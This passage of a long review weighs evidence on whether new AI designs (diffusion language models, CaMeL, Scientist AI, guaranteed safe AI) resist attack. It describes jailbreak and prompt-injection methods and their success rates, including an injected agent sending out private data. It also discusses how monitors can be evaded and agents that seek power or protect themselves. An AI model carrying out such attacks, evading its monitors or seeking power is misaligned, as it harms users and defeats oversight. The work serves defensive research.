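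Unsafe content that gets into an answer also tends to stay. Lee and colleagues tracked tokens whose internal representation resembled harmful content when the software kept them. In successful jailbreaks, 80 percent of these tokens still looked harmful 32 steps later. Even in failed jailbreaks, 64 percent did.

In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found behavior closer to self-correction than to filtering. When an attack replaced some of a model's predictions partway through, the model recovered partly or not at all, depending on the timing. They also found that a model leans toward refusing or complying before it writes anything. With every position still masked, the ratio of the probability of refusal words to that of compliance words was 5 to 11 times higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones. For a plain harmful request,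 much of the decision therefore seems to come before the first step, which leaves less for the later steps to filter.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because the model can revise its predictions for masked positions but not the tokens already kept. A word of agreement in an early prediction can be replaced by a refusal, as He and colleagues observed, provided the software hasn't kept it. If it has, the rest of the answer will usually be consistent with that word. D, averaged over 100 requests, can also fall steadily even if each answer is fixed after a few steps, because different answers become fixed at different times and most are refusals.

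Provisional refusals can disappear in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that a refusal word had been the leading prediction at some position in 98 percent of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the software kept one in only 4.1 percent of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before the software kept a word in safe answers, compared with about 7 in unsafe ones. The process therefore seems to favour whichever continuation is stronger and more persistent, whether or not it is safe.

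Newer designs could behave differently. *How to Build a Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, 2026) starts from simple masked diffusion and covers additions such as iterative refinement and built-in error correction. A model that could revise tokens it had already kept would come closer to the process He and colleagues imagined, although it could also overwrite a refusal.

### Defences and their measured effect

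If early tokens matter this much, developers can try to change which ones the software keeps. Li and colleagues found that always keeping the most confident predictions favours harmful tokens under a jailbreak. Choosing at random instead lowered the success rate of one set of jailbreaks by about 10 points but made the text less fluent. Their defence, DiffuGuard, therefore adds randomness mainly in the early steps. It also checks each block for signs of an attack, then masks and rewrites the suspicious parts. Across six attacks and four models, DiffuGuard cut the average attack success rate from 47.9 to 14.7 percent.

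It did less well when another team tested it. Lee and colleagues compared it with their own defence, which shifts the model's internal state towards refusal and rewrites the first block if a detector flags it as unsafe. They also tested adding a simple safety reminder to the instructions. The table gives average success rates over three attacks on JailbreakBench.

| Defence | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
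| None | 41.4% | 18.5% |
| Safety reminder | 50.7% | 15.8% |
| DiffuGuard | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 22.7% | 17.3% |

DiffuGuard more than doubled the attack success rate on Dream, and the safety reminder helped one model but hurt the other. Researchers may not tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so the comparison could be unfair to DiffuGuard. But even with the best defense for LLaDA, the attack by Wen and colleagues succeeded 63.4 percent of the time. When Gan and colleagues also tried a safety reminder against their adapted attack, the success rate stayed at around 70 percent on HarmBench and rose on JailbreakBench for all three models they tested.

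Wang and colleagues tried a smaller change. If a refusal word stays among the leading predictions for three early steps in a row, the software keeps it before it can drop out. On HarmBench, this lowered the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests from 28.8 to 23.3 percent for LLaDA and from 10.0 to 5.3 percent for Dream. Under the attack by Wen and colleagues, it lowered Dream's rate from 26.5 to 12.8 percent. The improvement is modest, but accuracy on school mathematics problems hardly changed, and the method follows directly from what Wang and colleagues had measured.

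A developer could also try to detect attacks without changing how the model writes. Bach and colleagues used the ratio of refusal words to compliance words as a first alarm. They scored it by how often it ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where guessing would score 0.5. The alarm scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on plain harmful requests, but between 0.15 and 0.49 on the attacks by Wen and Zhang and their colleagues, which it ranked below harmless requests more often than not. Bach and colleagues then added two signals that track how quickly the model's predictions change as it writes. When they varied the settings of known attacks, every version that escaped all three signals also failed to produce harmful content. They did not report testing the detector against a new attack designed to fool it, which would be a harder test.

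Safety training is the remaining option. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests that included blanks for it to fill in, and reported that it rejected many more of them. If that result holds at larger scale, the weakness comes at least partly from safety training that developers had not yet adapted to diffusion models.

### Commercial diffusion models

Almost all of this evidence comes from research models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The exception is a small test on Google's Gemini Diffusion. The model had no public programming interface, so He and colleagues tried their new attack by hand on ten JailbreakBench requests and got unsafe output for five. They treat the result as preliminary, and ten attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate. But the test shows that the attack can work on a commercial diffusion model whose internals the attacker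 can't see.

Larger models have arrived since then. Google released DiffusionGemma as an open model in June 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Google open-sources speedy DiffusionGemma text diffusion model*). In October, Inception released Mercury 3, which, according to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, writes 1,068 tokens per second and is more than 40 times as large as Mercury 1. Wang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to more complex diffusion designs, and the same caution applies to the results on attacks and defences.

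Speed is the main attraction of these models, but it can make them less safe. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbroken diffusion models produced harmful text about twice as fast as autoregressive models of the same size. Speed would also weaken the safety blessing, if it were real, because a developer can make a diffusion model faster by filling more positions at each step, which leaves fewer steps for correction. With α at 0.9, a 128-token answer could keep up to 3 percent of its initial distance from safety if written in 32 steps, and up to 43 percent if written in 8.

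## Can any design guarantee safety by construction?

Two kinds of design have safety proofs whose conditions real systems can meet. Some image classifiers provably keep the same answer when an attacker makes a small enough change to a picture, and some software for AI agents limits which actions hostile text can trigger. Neither guarantee covers a plain request for harmful information. Three proposals from 2022 to 2025 are meant to provide much broader safety, but their assumptions are far harder to check.

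### Certified image classifiers

A classifier has certified robustness on an image if there is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter its answer. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including those nobody has invented yet, so a stronger attack can't overturn it the way later attacks overturned the claims about Bayesian networks.

The best-known method is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. Software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the classifier picks the leading category with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change shorter than

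R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5, there are two categories, and 90 percent of the noisy copies are classified as "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Altering the picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. A shift of length *d* can lower the share classified as "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5) at worst, which stays above one half as long as *d* is below 0.64.

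The proof assumes nothing about the classifier inside, so the guarantee does not come from the classifier's architecture. The software can only estimate p_A from a sample of noisy copies, which leaves a small chance, set by the tester, of a wrong certificate.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a guarantee into the network by limiting its Lipschitz constant, the measure of sensitivity used earlier to analyse mixture-of-experts models. If a two-category classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and an input's score is 0.3 above the dividing line, no change to the input smaller than 0.3 can push the score across the line.

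Keeping the constant low in a deep network is difficult because the usual upper bound multiplies the constants of all the layers. With 32 layers at 1.1 each, the bound is about 21, so the certified radius is about 21 times smaller. Hu and colleagues used only operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations and shifts. They gave up attention, whose sensitivity is hard to bound, and ordinary convolution.

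The table gives results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a proof.

| Method | Size of change covered | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
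| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

For perturbations of size 1.0, LipNeXt beat the best earlier network of its kind by 8 points but certified fewer images than randomized smoothing had in 2019. Its guarantee, unlike smoothing's, involves no sampling and no chance of error.

Methods based on smoothing have improved too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 1.5, above every method in its comparison. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that systems using a diffusion model as part of certification certified more ImageNet pictures than its own method, but took 9 to 12 times as long.

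These sizes are small. A change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by its full range of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The attacks on VMamba and other classifiers could alter every pixel. Changing every value in a 224-by-224 colour picture by 1/255 of its range gives a change of size about 1.5, and changing each by 4/255 gives about 6. Most of the certificates in the table don't cover even the weaker of those attacks.

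The guarantee holds only if the attacker's change to the picture stays within the certified size. Anyone can check the mathematics, but whether the change stays that small depends on who controls the picture. Someone who can put a sticky note in front of the camera can make a larger change. Even within the certified size, the guarantee is only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct.

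Nor does this approach extend easily to harmful requests, because a jailbreak can change the wording by any amount.

### CaMeL and prompt injection

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, a system meant to limit what prompt injection can make an AI agent do, even if a language model follows the hostile instructions. CaMeL extends software developer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models.

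Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and returns values from it, but can't use any tools. An interpreter then runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. Text in the email can't add a fourth step, because the privileged model finished the program without seeing the email. This property is called control-flow integrity.

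A hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so CaMeL also has security policies. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, and a policy can then block the message or require the user's approval.

CaMeL's guarantee comes from its interpreter and the rules it enforces, which are part of the deployment rather than the architecture of either language model. Both models can remain as easy to fool as before. CaMeL also treats the user's requests as trusted, so it does nothing to stop someone from asking for help with a crime.

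The CaMeL paper acknowledges that prompt injection is not fully solved. Someone has to write and maintain the security policies, and people who must approve too many actions may start approving them without looking.

### How CaMeL did in later tests

CaMeL's developers reported that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the benchmark's banking tasks. With security policies on, it blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed the user's task in only 18 of 48 attack-free runs. Turning the policies off roughly doubled the number of completed tasks and let a few attacks through.

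Many of the blocked attacks were easy to block. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action the user's task would never include, so a program written in advance was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program already contained the kind of action the attacker wanted, so safety depended on the policies.

CaMeL also held up against adaptive attacks. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that could observe only whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, let through 28.0 percent of the adaptive ones. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

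CaMeL's guarantee weakened when several agents worked together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran systems in which one agent delegates work to others and each agent has its own copy of CaMeL without security policies. One agent could include text from a database in its instructions to a second agent, whose planner then treated hostile text as a request from its user. In one demonstration, the second agent sent private data to an outside address.

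Such failures were rare. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. Without CaMeL, rates ranged from 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped the remaining successful attacks.

On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step when the data showed it needed one.

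This is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write one long program with branches for whatever might appear. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and the system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

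An attacker still couldn't add new actions, but could display a false button to make the agent take a harmful branch of its own program. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click on the same point on the screen might close a window or open a malicious site.

A partial version of CaMeL may offer no protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified control, based on CaMeL's central idea, on agents that type commands into a computer. The control did not measurably reduce successful attacks, though this result does not extend to every version of CaMeL.

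### Is CaMeL's guarantee proved?

Garby and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees the security of the programs CaMeL generates and runs. They found two ways these programs can leak secrets. In one, a program changes a public variable only if a secret value, such as a bank balance, is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it but not otherwise, so anyone who sees it unchanged can infer that the balance is not low.

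The other leak is outside the interpreter. When a policy blocks a program, ordinary software starts another attempt. Whether an attempt was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that it prevents such leaks. The proof covers every program in the language, although a program can explicitly mark untrusted data as trusted. In the banking tests, their agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on, and 2 of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

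In both of those runs, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent marked the file as trusted because the task required it. Without permission to mark files as trusted, the agent resisted the attack but couldn't do legitimate tasks of this kind.

CaMeL's guarantee depends on accurate tracking, correct policies and a user request that doesn't leave the decision to outside text. A computer-checked proof can establish that the tracking is accurate. *CaMeLoT* (2026) uses temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, to help verify CaMeL systems before they run. But people still have to decide whether a policy permits the right actions.

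Developers can check the last assumption by sorting tasks by how much each one delegates, as Ma and colleagues did. Standard attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 percent of the time when users let outside content determine the action, and at most 63.9 percent of the time on other tasks.

### Objective-driven AI

CaMeL's rules cover particular actions, such as sending an email. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, sketched an architecture that would apply objectives to everything an AI system does. LeCun (2023) presented it as "objective-driven AI".

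The design has separate modules for perceiving the world, predicting the results of actions and scoring those results. To choose its actions, the system looks for the sequence with the lowest total predicted cost:

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ = M(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here *M* is the world model, which predicts the next state *s* from the current state and an action *a*, and *C* is the cost. Developers fix part of the cost in advance, and that part can include guardrails that penalise dangerous outcomes. If the cost is right, the system should be controllable, because it acts only to reduce that cost.

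In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) objects that choosing those costs remains unsolved. He focuses on the fixed module, whose role is loosely like that of pain and other innate drives in people. He accepts that the architecture might lead to kind and controllable AI, but only if someone works out how to write a cost that produces those motives.

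Developers who want a robot to avoid distressing people might penalise it whenever its camera detects an unhappy face. The robot could reduce the penalties by treating people well or by pointing the camera at the wall, and a better planner would be better at finding both solutions.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to the architecture that might address his objections. It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but argues that neither are current methods such as training on human feedback. That is a fair defence of the design as a research direction, but it does not offer a guarantee of safety.

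LeCun has also argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Even if he is right, developers would still have to choose the system's objectives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that even harmless-looking goals can lead an AI agent to protect itself and seek power, because doing so helps it achieve almost any goal.

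The design is safe only if its written costs match what people want in every situation the planner can reach and its world model predicts the results accurately. Developers can compare predictions with real outcomes and test in simulation whether the planner stays within a guardrail. These tests can expose a bad cost, but passing them doesn't establish that the cost is right in untested situations.

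### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues would avoid the problem of choosing goals by building a system that has none. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. Both would keep track of their uncertainty.

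A system with no goals could still help control an AI agent that has them. Before the agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

The proposal calls this "safe by design" and describes several ways to keep goals from emerging. Training would reward accurate explanations, regardless of what the system's answers caused in the real world. The system would also keep no lasting internal state that it could use to pursue a plan. Users could ask about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This should prevent self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that changes the result.

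Bengio and colleagues also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, which should bring it closer to the single best solution to its training objective. That solution is the correct probabilities given the data and the initial assumptions.

The argument has the same weakness as the 2020 theorem about Bayesian neural networks, because a property of the ideal system may not hold for an approximation. The proposal discusses the limits of finite training, but knowing that a best solution exists doesn't show how close a particular system is to it or which mistakes remain.

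Mistakes would matter most when the system guarded a capable agent. Suppose the system approved one in 1,000 harmful actions. If the errors were independent, an agent that proposed 1,000 different harmful actions would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learned which actions the system misjudged could raise that chance.

The separation between answering and acting is also easy to undo. Anyone could write software that repeatedly queries the model for the action most likely to achieve a goal and then carries it out. The combination would be an agent, even though the model only answered questions. Bengio and colleagues expect people to use the system alongside agents, so they need it to stay honest there as well as on its own.

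Their 2025 paper is a research plan, not a test of a finished system, and Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop the idea. The safety argument depends on training that produces honest probabilities and no hidden goals. Researchers could compare the system's forecasts with later events, and check whether its answers change when its input suggests that people will act on them. Forecasts of catastrophe are much harder to check, because there are few past cases to compare them with and waiting for new ones would mean failing to prevent them.

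### Guaranteed safe AI

Bengio also contributed to a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024). It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. It compares this requirement with the standards for critical infrastructure.

The framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that other people can check. The result has the form:

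if the world behaves as the model describes, the system will satisfy the specification

One objection is that the world model may omit something important, in which case the proof remains valid but doesn't apply to the real situation. A model for a lift controller needs to cover a motor, a cable and some doors, but a model for a general-purpose assistant would have to cover people, companies and other AI systems, including how they react to what the assistant does.

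Another objection concerns the specification. In the Scientist AI proposal, Bengio and colleagues themselves write that it "appears impossible" to define formally the difference between morally right and wrong behaviour without listing every case. Developers can write narrower specifications, for instance that a chemical plant's pressure must stay below a limit, but a proof would then cover only the pressure, not other harms.

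The framework can allow for some of this uncertainty. A verifier could use several world models, or calculate a probability of failure instead of providing an absolute guarantee. Engineers could compare the models' predictions with measurements, and outside experts could look for harmful outcomes that the specification permits. These checks are most practical for a system with a limited job and known surroundings.

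The programming language by Garby and colleagues is a small-scale example of the same approach. Its world consists mainly of a program and labels recording where the program's data came from, and its specification covers only how data may flow. It still didn't stop the attack through the payment file, because the proof could not represent what the user wanted.

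## How do these claims arise and spread?

Most claims that a new architecture is safer are based on experiments rather than proofs, and the researchers who make them usually state some limits in the same paper. Writers who repeat the claims often keep the main result but leave out the test conditions. Recent studies suggest that overstatement is common in AI research generally, but there is much less evidence about its causes. No one can work out from published papers what share of safety claims are wrong, because researchers don't choose at random which claims to re-test.

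### The wording of six claims

The last column gives the first contrary evidence from other researchers.

| Claim | Strongest wording | Limit stated in the same paper | Failure shown in the same paper? | Contrary evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks (Hinton and colleagues, 2018) | "far more resistance to white box adversarial attacks" | No clear advantage on pictures made to fool another network | Partly | 2019 |
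| Neural ODEs (Yan and colleagues, 2019) | "intrinsic robustness" | The distance between two outputs can grow exponentially | No | 2020 |
| Bayesian networks (Carbone and colleagues, 2020) | "Robustness" to gradient attacks, in the title | The theorem needs unlimited data and very large networks | No | 2024 |
| VMamba (Du and colleagues, March 2024) | "superior adversarial robustness compared to Transformer architectures" | The lead shrinks as models grow | Partly | June 2024 |
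| Longer reasoning (Zaremba and colleagues, January 2025) | Attack success "tends to zero" | "with important exceptions" | Yes | Later in 2025 |
| Diffusion language models (He and colleagues, February 2026) | "safety blessing" | "not absolute" | Yes | July 2025, before the claim |

The abstracts of the three most recent papers all include a hedge but tend to omit how the researchers ran the tests. Du and colleagues mention "scalability weaknesses" in the same sentence as VMamba's superior robustness. But readers have to reach the methods section to learn how weak the attacks on whole images were, and VMamba's advantage disappears under stronger attacks.

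An abstract can also state a claim more strongly than the body of the paper does. The abstract by He and colleagues describes their analysis as "showing that the diffusion trajectory induces a stepwise reduction effect", so someone who read only the abstract would think they had demonstrated the effect. In the body, they only "hypothesize" it and write that the steps "may act as a filter".

This pattern also appears outside AI research. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), Thelwall had a language model rate how strongly thousands of articles stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. The discussion was the most cautious section in six of the eight journals. All eight belonged to one publisher, none specialised in machine learning, and Thelwall used a single AI judge without checking it against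 human readers. Still, people and AI systems that summarise papers from their abstracts probably present the findings too confidently.

### VMamba in a survey

Seven months after Du and colleagues' paper, *Mamba in Vision* (Rahman, Tutul and colleagues, 2024), a long survey, summarised its findings in two paragraphs. The summary began with VMamba's vulnerability to attack, then stated that VMamba "exhibits stronger adversarial robustness than Transformer architectures", especially in smaller models. So it kept the most important caveat in the original abstract.

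They did not mention the size of the pixel changes or the number of steps. They also left out that Swin, the transformer, did far better than VMamba at every model size when Du and colleagues blanked out whole patches of a picture.

The survey also changed the meaning of the caveat about size. Du and colleagues had found that VMamba's *lead* over Swin shrinks as the models grow. The survey's version, that VMamba's "robustness diminishes with increasing model complexity", is wrong. The larger VMamba models withstood the attacks better than the smallest one did, but Swin improved faster with size.

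The survey by Rahman and colleagues also repeated a doubtful recommendation. Du and colleagues believed that Δ, the step size that controls how fast VMamba forgets, defends the larger models, and they suggested strengthening that role. But Δ probably only interfered with the attack used in this test, so a developer who followed the advice might get a better score on the test without making the model any harder to fool.

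### OpenAI's reasoning result in the news

Zaremba and colleagues dated an early version of their paper January 21, 2025, and OpenAI published a post about it the next day. The post calls the evidence "initial" and says that attack success often falls "to near zero", "although significant exceptions remain". It then lists limitations, including that an automated attacker kept succeeding on some harmful requests however long the model reasoned. Its main omission is a test with 40 human attackers, in which longer reasoning helped only modestly.

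Willison quoted the paper's abstract on his blog the same day, including the exceptions. VentureBeat quoted the "near zero" sentence from OpenAI's post but stopped just before the clause about exceptions, though its article later explained that attackers could find loopholes when the rules were ambiguous.

Some of the coverage exaggerated the weaknesses instead. VentureBeat wrote that attackers were "actively exploiting inference time", but OpenAI's researchers had found these weaknesses in their own tests. The Decoder's *"Nerd sniping" and "think less" attacks emerge* led with two ways to exploit reasoning and described the first, trapping a model in useless thought, as an established attack. Zaremba and colleagues had called it a "possible novel strategy", mainly because attacks succeeded more often when a model reasoned for unusually long. They had seen an automated attacker distract the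 model this way in only some cases. The Decoder also did not mention the exception for harmful requests, probably the one that matters most to someone worried about misuse.

The least accurate account was Swisher Post's *OpenAI may be on the brink of ending adversarial attacks*. It mentioned no exceptions and credited OpenAI with methods that the paper doesn't use, such as running several versions of a model and comparing their outputs.

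### Do AI papers generally overstate their results?

Complaints about overclaiming in machine learning predate most of the architectures in question. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt criticised papers that present speculation as explanation, fail to identify which change produced an improvement, or use technical terms that suggest more than the evidence supports. All three problems have since appeared in work on safer architectures. In early comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks, researchers credited the design for gains that came partly from training, and the term "safety blessing" greatly overstates a result that follows from an assumption. Lipton and Steinhardt argued from examples, though, and did not measure how common these problems were.

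In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far the wording of claims in machine learning papers goes beyond the papers' own evidence. They collected 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 papers and had eight language models score each one from 0 to 1, with higher scores for greater overstatement. In a demonstration, they reworded one claim several ways while keeping the evidence the same. The version with "formally prove" scored 0.85, and the one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. The models' scores agreed reasonably well with those of two human evaluators, but the comparison covered only 30 claims.

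*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards, where a model can take first place with a slightly higher average score. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner lacked at least one property that people would expect of a better model. For example, its lead was too small to matter, or disappeared when Oh removed a single dataset.

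Researchers also often test a few models and draw a conclusion about all of them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. The odds of this rose by about 23 percent a year. Claims about architectures generalize in a similar way. He et al. wrote about diffusion language models in general, even though one of the three open models they tested resisted their attack much better than the other two.

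None of these studies looked specifically at claims that a design is safer, so their evidence about such claims is indirect. They also offer little evidence about motives. James and colleagues blame pressure to publish quickly and attract attention, which is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. Gringras and Salahshoor say they don't know why researchers chose the models they did.

### Other explanations

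These claims may arise because nobody has yet designed attacks for a new architecture when it is first tested. The attack that exploited capsule networks' voting system, for example, came three years after the claim. But this explanation fits other cases poorly. Errors in the attack code inflated the results for Bayesian networks, and effective attacks on diffusion language models already existed when He and colleagues made their claim. Zaremba and colleagues avoided part of the problem by designing their own new attacks on reasoning models.

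A safety test may also reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and the amount of computing used in training. The title is their word for presenting such improvements as progress in safety.

Zaremba and colleagues conceded that this criticism could apply to their work, because longer reasoning makes a model better at most things. They replied that their tests don't inherently measure capability, and that Ren and colleagues had found that models trained with more computing power were less resistant to jailbreaks. This reply is convincing for jailbreaks but less so for the mathematics problems, where the results were clearest, because resisting the attack there largely means solving the problem correctly. In the image tests, longer reasoning also raised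 accuracy on unaltered pictures, so at least some of the improvement was probably general.

A safety gain that comes from general ability still helps the model's users. But other ways of making the model more capable might produce the same gain, which weakens the case for crediting a particular design or method. Safetywashing doesn't explain every claim. VMamba and Swin had similar accuracy on ordinary pictures, so a difference in general ability can't account for VMamba's lead under attack.

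Commercial interest may well encourage some of these claims, but researchers with no product to sell also make them. OpenAI sells access to reasoning models and benefits if customers believe that more reasoning makes those models safer. But it reported the exceptions prominently in both its paper and its post, and the most exaggerated headline came from a news site. Du and colleagues, at the University of Sydney, were testing a design that other researchers had developed.

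### Why a count of refuted claims would mislead

Researchers are rewarded for novel attacks as well. He et al. announced the safety blessing and a way around it in the same paper, and advertised the attack as the "first successful jailbreak of Gemini Diffusion". Breaking a new model is a much more striking result than confirming that it is slightly more robust, so claims that hold up probably attract fewer papers. The 2022 finding that mixture-of-experts image classifiers resist small pixel changes better than dense ones may be an example. Later work on mixture-of-experts models has mostly studied refusals in language models, so the original finding has been neither refuted nor well confirmed.

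An invented example shows how much this could distort a count. Suppose researchers make 100 claims that a design is safer, and half are wrong. Other teams publish accurate re-tests of 40 of the wrong claims but only 10 of the correct ones. Of those 50 re-tests, 80 percent refute the claim. Dividing the 40 refutations by all 100 claims gives 40 percent, which is too low because ten wrong claims were never re-tested. Nobody can recover the true figure of 50 percent from either number without knowing how researchers choose what to re-test. The six claims in the table can't provide a rate, since each drew enough attention for someone to publish contrary evidence.

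The date of the count matters too. The mistakes behind the Bayesian results went undiscovered for four years, so a claim from 2026 may be uncontradicted only because it is new. Many claims are also only partly right. VMamba's lead over Swin, for example, held up in later tests of the smallest models but not consistently among the largest. That counts as a refutation only if the claim was about VMamba at every size.

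## What evidence should be required before such a claim is believed?

Before believing that an architecture makes models safer, readers should require evidence that people who understood the new design tried hard to break it, and tried just as hard to break the old one. The difference in results has to be too large for chance or a faulty judge to explain. The two models also have to match in nearly everything else for the architecture to get the credit. This advice isn't new, but developers have often thought they had tested a defence properly when they hadn't.

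### Attacks designed for the model under test

By early 2019, researchers had broken most published defences against adversarial examples soon after they appeared. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) responded with a checklist for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Developers should state a precise threat model, assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and release their code and trained models. Several other items help catch weak testing. For instance, if doubling the number of steps in an attack raises its success rate, the original attack stopped too early. Testers should also count the model as failing on a picture if any of their attacks fools it. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, its robust accuracy is zero, although testing with either attack alone would give 50 percent.

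The checklist comes with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and some of the strongest defences of the time failed at least one. By the paper's standard, an attack that exceeds the stated threat model, for example by changing pixels more than the defence was meant to handle, may be a useful finding but doesn't refute the claim.

Testing improved between 2017 and 2020, but not enough. Almost no developers had tried adaptive attacks in 2017, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around all 13 defences they examined from leading conferences. Developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, and the attacks that worked were simpler than the ones they had tried. One of the 13 defences was a change of architecture, an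 activation function that kept only the largest values in each layer and deliberately hid the gradients. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks always need tuning by hand, but allowed that some of the defence techniques might still have merit.

Language model defences have also failed against attacks adapted to them. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against two defences that emphasise the user's instructions, and 2 percent of the time against one that trains the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against all three, and more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12.

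Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacker knew more about the defence. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request and checks whether it takes the same actions. The automated attack beat MELON 76 percent of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let through 71 percent of attacks, compared with 28 percent in *AutoDojo*. This may be partly because the attacker used by Nasr and colleagues could also see the filter's confidence score, though the tests differed in other ways too. Still, a reader who had seen only the 28 percent figure would have thought the filter much stronger than it was.

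In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of them. The comparison was unequal because so many people took part. The study also gave its attacks a lot of computing power, so it shows that these defences can fail but not how much computing power it takes to defeat them.

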